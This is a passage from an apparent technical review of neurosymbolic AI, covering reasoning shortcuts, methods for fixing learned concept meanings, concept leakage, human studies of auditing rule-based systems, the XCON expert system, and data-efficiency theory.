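Any extractor that achieves the best possible loss has learned the right concepts if the count of shortcuts is zero and the reasoning layer gives no advantage to a network that hedges between concepts with different answers. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet the second condition. A developer can therefore use a tool called countrss to estimate the number of shortcuts before training and find out whether the final answers alone could be enough to teach the right concepts.

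In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for conditions under which the rules allow only one assignment of meanings. They mostly assume that each of the network's outputs has a different meaning. In one example, outputs A, B, C and D should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, including one that swaps the meanings of B and C.

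Takemura and colleagues prove that if only the intended assignment of meanings fits the rules, then swapping any two meanings must break a rule. But other assignments can fit even when every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each is one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but the assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 still fit. Nobody has yet found a general condition that guarantees that only the intended assignment fits.

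A developer can still check a set of rules by having a logic solver search for a second assignment of meanings to the symbols that fits. In the worst case, this is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Takemura and colleagues ran this search on eight benchmarks, and each took about half a second or less, although they stopped a search once it had found 10,000 alternatives. Requiring each symbol to have a different meaning removed every shortcut in only two of the eight, both small arithmetic tasks.

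On BDD-OIA, a benchmark made from real driving scenes, the searches found at least 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues then tried a repair procedure that sets the meaning of one output at a time. It had to set all 21, so none of the meanings came from the rules. But they used only a handful of artificial examples for this benchmark, and the full training set might rule out many of the shortcuts.

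### What it costs to fix the meanings

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. A few labels can be enough if the rules determine the rest. In the example with four outputs, labelling B as 1 leaves two of the eight assignments, and labelling A as 0 leaves one. But a network that processes the whole road scene at once could learn the right concepts for every labelled combination and still get the unlabelled ones wrong. In the worst case, someone would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million. Pretrained models could provide the labels with less human effort, but Marra and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may inherit those models' mistakes about the concepts.

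Training on several tasks at once can replace some of the concept labels. If the network has to give the right answers for both the car and the ambulance, it can no longer classify a lone pedestrian as a red light. The number of readings that fit falls from 27 to 4. When there is a pedestrian, the network can still be wrong about whether there is also a red light, because the light doesn't change the right answer for either vehicle.

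The number of possible readings depends on which tasks the network is trained on. With the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, adding a label for whether the first digit is larger cuts the 60 readings to 15. Adding the product of each pair instead cuts them to 4. Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and product leave only the intended reading, but the network could still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2. Using all three labels leaves only the intended reading. The developer has to collect answers for every task, and there is no general recipe for finding tasks that work.

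Sometimes an extra rule helps. A developer could add that a red light and a green light never appear together. A network that reported a pedestrian as a red light would then break the rule if the scene also contained a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes, and many tasks have no useful rule to add. In addition, for example, the rules are already complete.

Reconstruction requires no labels. The developer adds a second network that has to redraw the input from the concepts, which it can't do if the concept extractor reads two different digits as the same one. In the example with 60 readings, this would eliminate the 24 that merge digits but not the other 36, which give each digit its own value. The method is also impractical for photographs of streets, because a few yes-or-no concepts don't contain enough information to redraw one.

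Entropy maximisation, another method that needs few resources, encourages the network to spread its predictions evenly over all the concepts. This discourages it from merging concepts but doesn't push it towards the right meanings.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested these methods on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the digit task whose training data contain only some of the possible pairs. They measured concept F1, which combines how often the network is right when it reports a concept with how many instances of that concept it finds. With DeepProbLog, reconstruction alone scored 7%, entropy maximisation 1%, and labelling every 4 and 9 in the data also 1%. All three together scored 98%, but the same combination scored only 35% with semantic loss, so it doesn't work reliably.

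### Warnings from an ensemble

If a developer can't eliminate the shortcuts, the next best thing is to know which concepts they affect. A single trained system's confidence doesn't reliably show this, because it tends to be very high even for concepts the system has learned wrongly.

Part of the reason is that systems commonly treat concepts as independent. Suppose a system has to say whether two images differ, and they show a 1 and a 0. The correct answer fits both the intended reading, 1, 0, and the flipped one, 0, 1, so a system that reflected this uncertainty would give each a probability of 50%. With independent concepts, it would have to give each image a 50% chance of being a 1. That would also assign 25% to 0, 0 and 25% to 1, 1, which both lead to the wrong answer. Training penalises this, so the system becomes confident in one reading.

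A method called bears trains an ensemble of concept extractors and encourages them to disagree. One extractor might label a lone pedestrian as a red light while another labels it as a pedestrian. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 50%, so the user can see that neither label should be trusted. If the data determine what a green light is, all the extractors will recognise it and its average probability will stay high.

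Ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors have been enough in experiments, but training them takes several times as much computation as training one. NeSyDM avoids this by using a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and can therefore represent dependencies between them. Neither method corrects the concepts, but both can help people choose which ones to label. Marconato and colleagues report that this requires fewer labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single system. Even when extractors agree, they could all have made the same mistake.

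### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes have produced the most striking results with few labels. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

P(concept *c* | image) = exp(−*d_c*²) / Σ exp(−*d*²),

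where *d_c* is the distance to the prototype for *c* and the sum covers all the competing concepts. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9", and there are no other options, the probability of a 4 is about 88%.

The rules still guide the training on unlabelled images, but each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to the prototypes. For example, if an image of a 4 lies near the prototype for "4", the rules are less able to change its label to "9" just because that would give the right sum.

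Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with standard training on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic (patterns of coloured shapes) and BDD-OIA. For MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, they labelled one image per concept. They also tested a more conventional use of the same labels, pretraining the network on them before the usual training. On those two datasets, the pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. The table shows concept F1 for DeepProbLog.

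| Training method | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 4% | 25% | 8% |
| Pretraining on the labelled images | 55% | 91% | 5% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 94% | 16% |

The rises from 4% to 96% and from 25% to 94% overstate what prototypes add, because they also include the effect of having labels. Pretraining on the labels accounts for most of the gain on Kand-Logic, but on MNIST-EvenOdd, using the labels for prototypes worked much better than pretraining on them.

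The method depends on having a label for each concept. On Kand-Logic, leaving one concept unlabelled reduced the score from 94% to 65%, and leaving two unlabelled reduced it to 42%.

It also depends on the images forming clusters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that if all the images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, one label per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every instance. This is plausible for handwritten digits and coloured shapes. It is less plausible for street scenes, where a pedestrian may take up a small part of an image that otherwise looks like one without a pedestrian.

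The BDD-OIA results suggest that this is a serious limitation. The researchers labelled 126 images with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, or 2,646 labels in total, but reached an F1 of only 16%. Even the improvement from 8% is uncertain, because the scores have a spread of 13 to 15 percentage points. Prototypes considerably reduced the merging of concepts, but an F1 of 16% is too low for auditing a car, and driving is the kind of application for which people most want an audit.

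### Information that leaks past the labels

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers label concepts in the training data and train a network to predict them. A second layer, usually a simple one, learns to predict the answer from those concepts. A user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Marra and colleagues include these models among the ways to give people and networks a shared vocabulary, although someone has to choose the concepts and usually label them too.

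Even accurate concepts can carry information not covered by their names, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a driving system has a single concept, "pedestrian", and should stop for people on the road but not for people on the pavement. The network could report a probability of 0.9 for someone on the road and 0.6 for someone on the pavement, and the second layer could learn to stop only above 0.75. If the auditor counts anything above 0.5 as a pedestrian, the concept is right in both cases. But the explanation "stopped because of a pedestrian" leaves out the pedestrian's position, which determined the decision.

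Leakage also spoils corrections. If a user sees 0.6 for a person who is plainly visible on the pavement and changes it to 1, the car will stop for no reason. The user's value was right for the concept, but the number encoded something else for the second layer.

One precaution is to train the concept extractor on the concept labels alone and freeze it before training the second layer. Training then does not reward the extractor for encoding extra information about the answer in its probabilities. Some may still be there, for example if distant pedestrians get lower probabilities because they are harder to see. Another precaution is to round each probability to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This removes the fine differences, and if accuracy then drops sharply, the system probably depended on them.

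Fixed rules leave less room for leakage because no second layer can learn to decode the numbers, but leakage can still occur if the rules are incomplete. Suppose drivers in the training data also stop at stop signs, which the rules don't mention. The network can then reduce its loss by reporting stop signs as red lights. The wrong symbols that Stein and colleagues found in Scallop's trained networks similarly compensated for a gap in the program's rules.

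When a system learns its rules as well as its concepts, both can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A system could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then learn to subtract the second from the first. If 1 means the sum is odd and 0 means it is even, this gives the right answer for every training pair. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which the training data leave out, it gives −1, which has no meaning. Concept labels are less effective against this kind of error, because a system can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

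### How to test the concepts

A good test needs concept-labelled examples that the developers did not use in training. The most informative ones separate concepts that usually occur together or lead to the same answer. For the car, these are scenes with a pedestrian but no red light, or a red light but no pedestrian. A random sample of city driving might contain few such scenes, so the testers may have to search for or stage them.

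Testers should score every concept separately, because the rules can give a network far more practice with some concepts than with others. Suppose a system learns to recognise digits from random pairs labelled only with the larger digit. The label is 9 for 19% of pairs but 0 for only 1%, so the network may recognise 9s well and 0s badly. An average over all ten digits would partly hide this. A table of how often the network reports each concept for each true one will also show when the network has swapped concepts, which a simple measure of merging would miss.

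Testers can also change one thing at a time. If they edit a pedestrian out of a picture, the probability of "pedestrian" should fall and the probability of "red light" should stay about the same. They can then give the system a new rule, such as the one for ambulances, and check its answers without retraining it. Another useful check is to train the system again from different random starting points. If the learned concepts vary widely between runs, the data don't determine them.

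McDermott's advice suggests a version of the test for human auditors. Testers replace the concepts' names with codes such as G0034 and show people images in which each concept is active. If people can't work out that G0034 stands for a red light, the original name probably gave auditors more information than the network's behaviour did.

The number of test examples needed depends on how rare the errors have to be. If a network misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, the chance that it finds all of them in *n* independent test scenes is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100, testers need about 300 scenes with pedestrians and no misses. For fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. They would need a new set for a different camera or for night driving if the first set didn't cover it.

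## Whether people can check and extend these systems

Even if "red light" in a system's record does mean a red light, the system can suit one auditing task and not others. An auditor may want to trace one answer to its cause after an accident, or to predict what a company's cars will do in a new city before the company sends them there. If she finds a fault, she or an engineer will want to change the behaviour without breaking anything else.

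In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, which covers 150 papers, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly divide auditing into verification, traceability and correction. They define verification as a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input. This is stronger than a person's prediction, but it covers only the properties someone has written down. They also define auditing as a capacity of the system's architecture, so a system can meet their definition even if no one has shown that a person can audit it.

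### What a trace gives an auditor

In the earlier driving example, the trace gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The auditor can redo the calculation that led to "stop". She can also set the red light's probability to zero, which lowers the probability of stopping to 0.2, and conclude that the red light was the reason. The trace accurately shows how the rules led to the decision, but not how the network chose its symbols. If the network mistook a shop sign for a red light, the trace contains the 0.9 but no mention of the sign. The auditor can spot the mistake by watching the video, but she can't find out why the network made it.

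Rules extracted from a trained network are less useful for auditing, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they often don't describe the computation the network uses. An auditor who uses them to trace the cause of an accident may reach a clear but wrong explanation.

Anyone who knows which concepts the network will output can use the rules to work out the system's answer to a new case. But the rules don't help an auditor predict what the network will output in fog or when a traffic light has an unfamiliar design.

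Traces are most useful for planning changes. If a company has stored the concept probabilities from a million past decisions, an engineer can run a new rule over them and list every decision that would have changed, without having the network process the images again. The list covers only situations the cars have already encountered, so it can miss bad effects in rare situations.

Understanding a system's rules and predicting its behaviour are also separate skills in people, so an auditor who can state the rules may still fail to predict what the system does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group of 51 people saw fully correct explanations of an AI's decisions. Afterwards, 23 of them could predict at least 80% of its decisions and 14 could state its rule, but only 12 could do both. In another group, whose explanations were 85% correct, 17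 people could state the rule, but only 8 of those could predict at least 80% of the decisions.

### Whether learned rules help people do a task

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner improves its own performance with data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone. Researchers measure this as a difference:

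explanatory effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone.

A positive effect means that the explanation helped, and a negative effect means that it did harm.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiment to meet Michie's standard. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples. Their 43 participants, all students who knew the logic programming language Prolog, read about an invented chemistry laboratory. They saw what two reactions turned various substances into, along with some pairs of substances labelled "exothermic" or "not exothermic". A pair was exothermic if one reaction turned the first substance into an intermediate and another turned the intermediate into the second. The puzzle was a relabelled family tree, with each exothermic pair corresponding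 to a grandparent and grandchild.

One of the 22 students who had to find the rule themselves succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, and 5.24 after they saw the four rules the program had learned. Practice could explain part of the rise, since they had already answered similar questions. But another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start and had no such practice, averaged 4.33, so the rules evidently helped a lot.

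This is good evidence that people can apply a short learned rule that they couldn't have found themselves. It is weaker evidence that people can audit these systems, because the students worked from clean symbols with no neural network involved, the rules were correct, and nobody had to find a fault.

In a separate experiment on what makes rules readable, Muggleton and colleagues showed 78 students rules about a family tree. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw the codes q1 and q2 instead. Average scores were higher with the real words on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. Readers seem to rely on names, so a misnamed concept can mislead them.

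Shorter programs weren't reliably easier to understand. Defining "great-grandparent" from mothers and fathers takes eight rules, but defining "parent" first reduces this to three. The shorter version helped only under some conditions, and the effect was marginal. The definition of "ancestor" needs few rules but refers to itself, since an ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 students could say what it meant, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". Some of them may have been tired, because "ancestor" always came last, but the number of rules is clearly a crude measure of how readable a program is.

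### When explanations do harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that a correct explanation can leave people worse off. They first used learned rules to teach noughts and crosses in three trials and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, won by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

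A program learned rules for winning a game in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair means holding two of the three places needed to win while the third is still free. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During training, half of them saw explanations in words and pictures, and the other half saw only which moves were right.

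The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose starting scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. They improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if people can absorb the whole rule and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, because a player can just look for the winning move. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. Judging by how participants described their strategies, the online group could absorb about two clauses and a group of university students about four. People who learn part of a long rule may apply that part confidently and go wrong.

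The evidence for harm is a little stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because the study tested three kinds of position, a cautious analyst would require p below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. But the groups were small, and the researchers had selected them for middling scores. The limits of two and four clauses are best read as rough guesses, and a professional auditor with a day to work would surely manage more clauses.

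The order of teaching also matters. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order. Some participants rediscovered that they could divide the problem into smaller ones. An auditor might understand a long set of rules by learning it in parts, if each part makes sense on its own.

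In these experiments, people wrote the templates that turned learned rules into ordinary language. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step with language models. The task was to choose the best test for finding a faulty component in a circuit. A good test divides the possible locations evenly. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits.

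The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 learned by themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The three groups did about equally well on circuits and on two related problems, finding a blocked water pipe and finding a number in a sorted list. Among the 56 people who started well, the experts' explanations worked better than both alternatives on circuits, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The language models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and newer ones may explain better. Developers still can't replace human participants with a model's opinion of what people will find clear, because language models acting as judges had preferred the longer machine-written explanations to the templates that had worked in earlier studies.

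### Seeing the rule and missing the mistake

An auditor's main job is to notice when a system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps with this, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Its shortest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed starting amount. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

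In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-part formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did when the predictions were good. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

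The numbers probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The amount of information also mattered, since people in the first two experiments who saw a formula with all eight features were the worst at predicting what the model would do. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites another experiment, of 100 people, in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

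These participants were members of the public, and a price formula isn't a neurosymbolic system. But a sum of two terms is about as readable as a reasoning layer can be, so the result weakens the assumption that people who can read a rule will catch its errors. It also suggests two easy precautions. Before opening the trace, an auditor could watch the video and write down what the car should have done, and the system could flag scenes that look unlike its training data.

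In the same study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by reading the formula, which plainly overvalued extra bathrooms. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Readable rules may therefore be more useful to a specialist looking for failures than to someone reviewing decisions one by one.

Direct tests of neurosymbolic systems with users are still rare. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) identifies only a handful of systems that combine neurosymbolic methods with human collaborators, and most of the papers it describes concern what the system can do. The closest to an audit is a study by Parikh and colleagues in which language models helped screen patients for cancer trials. The models extracted facts such as cancer stage and past treatment from medical records and arranged them under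 each trial's entry criteria. Research coordinators then checked this evidence and made the final decision. To test whether the explicit criteria helped the coordinators, researchers would have to give another group an equally accurate system without the criteria.

They would not necessarily help. Scaraggi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks, which include most audits, than in creative tasks.

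### Correcting one concept by hand

Concept bottleneck models, which predict the answer from labelled concepts, offer the simplest way to change a system's behaviour. Suppose such a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays by adding 1.5 times the probability of bone spurs to 2 times the probability of a narrowed joint. It estimates 0.8 for spurs and 0.1 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 1.4. A doctor who can see that the joint is narrowed changes 0.1 to 1, which corrects the grade to 3.2 without changing the network or the formula.

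Koh and colleagues, who popularised these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), found that correcting two concepts per knee X-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. However, they simulated the corrections by inserting the recorded labels. A doctor would sometimes choose the wrong concept to check or enter the wrong value. Even a correct value can make the answer worse if extra information has leaked into the concept's probability.

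A correction of this kind also fixes only one case. The network will misread the next narrowed joint in the same way unless developers collect the corrections and train on them, as Marra and colleagues suggest. Someone must then retest the network, because the training may have changed its other concepts too.

### Training a correction back into the network

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) proposes a way to question and revise a network that has no reasoning layer. The method uses Logic Tensor Networks to carry out d'Avila Garcez's cycle of extracting knowledge from a network and training it back in. The paper demonstrates the method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in four steps.

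1. The user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and supplies 150 images that show it and 150 that don't.
2. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, learns to tell the two sets apart from the activity in one of the network's inner layers. Its output becomes the degree of truth of "this image shows stripes".
3. The user asks a question in logic, and the system calculates how true the statement is, either for one image or across a whole collection.
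4. If the user dislikes the answer, she adds a rule, and further training adjusts the network to satisfy it.

One query was whether every striped animal of the horse family counts as a zebra. The statement had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images. The network therefore classified a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. To change this, the user added a rule that striped members of the horse family are not zebras unless they are black and white. The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations. For the quagga picture, the truth value of "zebra" fell to 0.08, while that of "striped and of the horse family" stayed at 0.97.

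The method gives users a precise way to ask for a change, and the network responded quickly. But the rise to 0.94 mainly shows that training increased the quantity it was designed to increase. A safe change also leaves other behaviour alone, and the demonstration doesn't compare the network's accuracy on other animals before and after. It also doesn't test whether users can write good queries, which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez concede isn't easy. They report that in earlier work on predicting income, credit risk and reoffending, similar rules made a network's treatment of different groups fairer without reducing its performance.

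As with semantic loss, the network can still break the new rule on the next image. A truth value of 0.94 is a fuzzy average and doesn't mean that 94% of images comply. A probe can show that a layer contains information about stripes, but the network may not use that information to recognise zebras. Retraining can also change the layer that the probe reads, so a careful user would refit and retest the probes after each revision.

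### XCON and the upkeep of readable rules

Editing a rule in a reasoning layer avoids these problems, because the new rule applies exactly as written from then on. The best-known large-scale test of this approach began in 1980, when the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started using an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, to check customers' orders. The system added missing parts and worked out how to fit everything together. It used if-then rules that engineers could read, and its symbols were reliable because they came from order forms and parts lists.

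*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes XCON after it had grown to about 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Each rule was readable, but the system's behaviour depended on how the rules worked together. When several rules matched the situation, the interpreter chose between them by general criteria, such as which had the more specific conditions. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot, and an engineer adds a more specific rule for orders that include a network card. The new rule runs first and puts the network card in that slot, so the controller goes further along and its cable no longer reaches the disk. Both rules look sensible, and neither mentions the cable. With 6,200 rules there are about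 19 million pairs that might interact, and some problems involve three or more rules. DEC responded with a new language, RIME, that required programmers to state the order of decisions.

XCON shows that a company can profit enough from a system of thousands of readable rules to keep paying for its upkeep. It also shows that a large system can be hard to extend even when people can read every rule. A neurosymbolic system adds another difficulty because its symbols come from a neural network, which can assign the wrong symbols to its inputs or assign different ones after developers retrain it.

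Researchers still promise that engineers will be able to add what they know. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) describes a system that a university team is building to inspect welds. A neural network will look for defects, and a graph of engineering rules will link them to likely causes. For example, tiny holes in a weld can mean that the welder moved too fast. Engineers will be able to add rules and override the system's conclusions. The project has no results yet, and a few hundred rules about welding may never cause the problems that XCON had.

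Language models should considerably reduce the cost of maintaining rules, because they can write and revise them far faster than DEC's engineers could. They can also generate test cases and look for rules that interfere with each other, and a solver can search for contradictions. But someone still has to decide whether each new rule is what the organisation wants, and a model that produces 60 changes in a minute leaves people with more to review. Proof checkers help only with requirements that someone has stated formally.

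People can't safely rely on a model's summary of the rules instead. Before teaching anyone in their 2025 experiment, Ai and colleagues checked the machine-written explanations by hand and had to reject some of the highest-rated ones for ignoring the structure of the circuit, a critical error. Today's models probably make fewer such mistakes, but an auditor who reads only summaries won't know which are wrong.

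### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could adapt the apartment experiments to test whether a reasoning layer improves audits. They would build a neurosymbolic system with known faults and train a purely neural network to give the same answers, right and wrong. They would then randomly assign professional auditors to three groups. One group would get the neurosymbolic system with its traces and rules. Another would get the neural network with the best available tools for explaining it, including any reasoning it writes out. The third would see only inputs and answers, to show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

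The faults should include a concept that the network misidentifies, a wrong rule, a missing rule and a misleadingly named concept. Auditors should also review many correct decisions, so that a person who objects to everything doesn't look like a good auditor. To test tracing, the researchers would count the faults each person located and the false alarms they raised, and record how long they took. To test prediction, they would ask each person to predict the system's answers to new cases. Each auditor would then repair a fault by whatever means the system allows, and the researchers would use hidden cases to count the errors the repair removed and those it introduced.

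Such a study is affordable. If auditors with ordinary tools find 60% of the faults and traces raise this to 75%, about 150 people per group, each looking for one fault, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be enough if each looked for several faults.

The researchers should repeat the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 rules. The chemistry experiment makes a benefit at 10 rules plausible, but the island game and XCON are reasons to expect it to shrink as rules are added. If the benefit disappears by 1,000 rules, developers of large systems would need another argument for calling them auditable.

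## Whether these systems need less data

A developer might want a reasoning layer even if nobody audits the system, because the rules could reduce the number of labelled examples needed. The effect should be easiest to see in long sums of handwritten digits, where a short rule covers many cases.

### What the addition rule saves on five digits

Suppose each training example consists of five images of digits and a label with their sum. There are 100,000 ordered combinations of digits and 46 possible sums, from 0 to 45. Of these combinations, 6,000 add up to 22, but only one (five 9s) adds up to 45. If all digits are equally common, a sum of 45 therefore occurs once in 100,000 examples on average.

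Using each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once gives 12,000 groups of five. For a plain network, which has to learn everything from examples, these training examples would cover at most 12% of the possible combinations and would probably not include a sum of 45. A system that already has the addition rule only needs to learn to recognise ten digits, and it can then add combinations that were not in its training data. Each digit appears about 6,000 times in the full data and would still appear about 300 times in 5% of it.

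This comparison exaggerates the plain network's difficulty, because the network doesn't have to learn every combination separately. If it learns that the order of the digits doesn't matter, the 100,000 combinations reduce to 2,002.

Long sums are also harder for the system with the rule. A label of 45 means that all five digits are 9, but a label of 22 leaves 6,000 possibilities. On average the sum provides about 4.7 bits, compared with 16.6 bits from labelling each digit. The rule helps the system make good use of the sums, but it can't recover all the information missing without digit labels.

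### What learning theory guarantees

When the final answers are enough to determine the concepts, theory can also put a limit on how many examples a system needs. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, proved such limits for systems in which one network reads each image separately. For addition, the digit error rate will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is at least

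*C* × (1/ε) × [*d* log(6*cMd*) log(2/ε) + log(1/δ)].

Here *M* is the number of images per example, *c* is the number of concepts (ten for digits), *d* measures how flexible the network is, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the task. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of examples the formula gives. Adding digits to each sum makes little difference, because *M* appears only inside a logarithm.

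The formula is this favourable because misreading a single digit always changes the sum, so training penalises the mistake. In multiplication, if one digit is zero, misreading the others doesn't change the product. For example, 0 × 1 × 1 and 0 × 1 × 2 are both 0. For rules like this, the general limit replaces 1/ε with *c*^(2*M*−2)/ε^*M*. With five digits and a target error rate of 1%, the first is 100 and the second is 10¹⁸. The second number is a guarantee for the worst possible mix of images, and real multiplication tasks can be much easier.

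The guarantees hold only if the rule is correct, the images come independently from the same source, and some setting of the network's parameters gets every answer right. Training must also find a setting that makes no mistakes on the training answers, which gradient descent may fail to do. Marconato and colleagues add that nobody has yet extended the result to networks that read a whole scene at once.

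He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, start from a stronger assumption, that the network already sorts the images into ten groups, one for each digit. Pretraining can bring a network close to this. Training then only has to work out which group is which digit. If the examples allow only one answer, the number needed is more than

(1/κ) × ln(*B*/ε),

where *B* is the number of possible combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For pairs of digits and a 1% error rate, this gives 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 examples. For five digits it gives 100,000 × ln(10,000,000), or about 1.6 million, which is more than 130 times the 12,000 groups available from MNIST. The formula is so cautious because it effectively waits until every combination has appeared, which a system with the rule shouldn't have to do.

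More examples help only if they contain the missing information. If the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 9, swapping 0 and 9 never changes it, so the system can confuse those digits however many examples it sees. Remainders after division by 3 or by 4 alone leave all ten digits uncertain, but in He and Li's experiments with these divisors, a network trained on both kinds of label learned every digit.

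These theorems put an upper limit on how much data a neurosymbolic system needs, but none of them is about plain neural networks. They don't show that plain networks need more data, so the claim of an advantage has to rest on experiments.

### Early successes with little data

Much of the early enthusiasm came from results on CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) describes a system that finds the objects in a picture, translates the question into a short program and runs the program on the objects. It learns to recognise concepts such as "red" and "cube" from the questions and answers. After training on 5,000 of the 70,000 training images, it identified the properties of objects with about 99% accuracy. According to *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a review, it answered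 98.9% of test questions correctly after training on 10% of the data, about 14 percentage points more than the best of the systems without explicit concepts.

The figure of 5,000 images does not account for the earlier training of the system's object detector, which used 4,000 generated images with a box drawn around each object. The detector learned from these boxes what counts as an object, which a network working from the whole picture would have to learn without them. The developers took this training step from NS-VQA, a neurosymbolic system built in 2018 for the same questions.

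Li and colleagues tested Scallop with less training data on handwritten formulas of up to seven symbols. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.9% with all the data to 95.7% with half and 93.0% with a quarter. However, the experiment doesn't show that rules reduce the need for data, because the three systems used for comparison were neurosymbolic too. One did as well as Scallop, another fell from 71.7% with all the data to 5.1% with a quarter, and the third never got above 4%. Building in the rules of formulas evidently didn't guarantee that a system would learn from few examples, or even from many, and the training method mattered at least as much.

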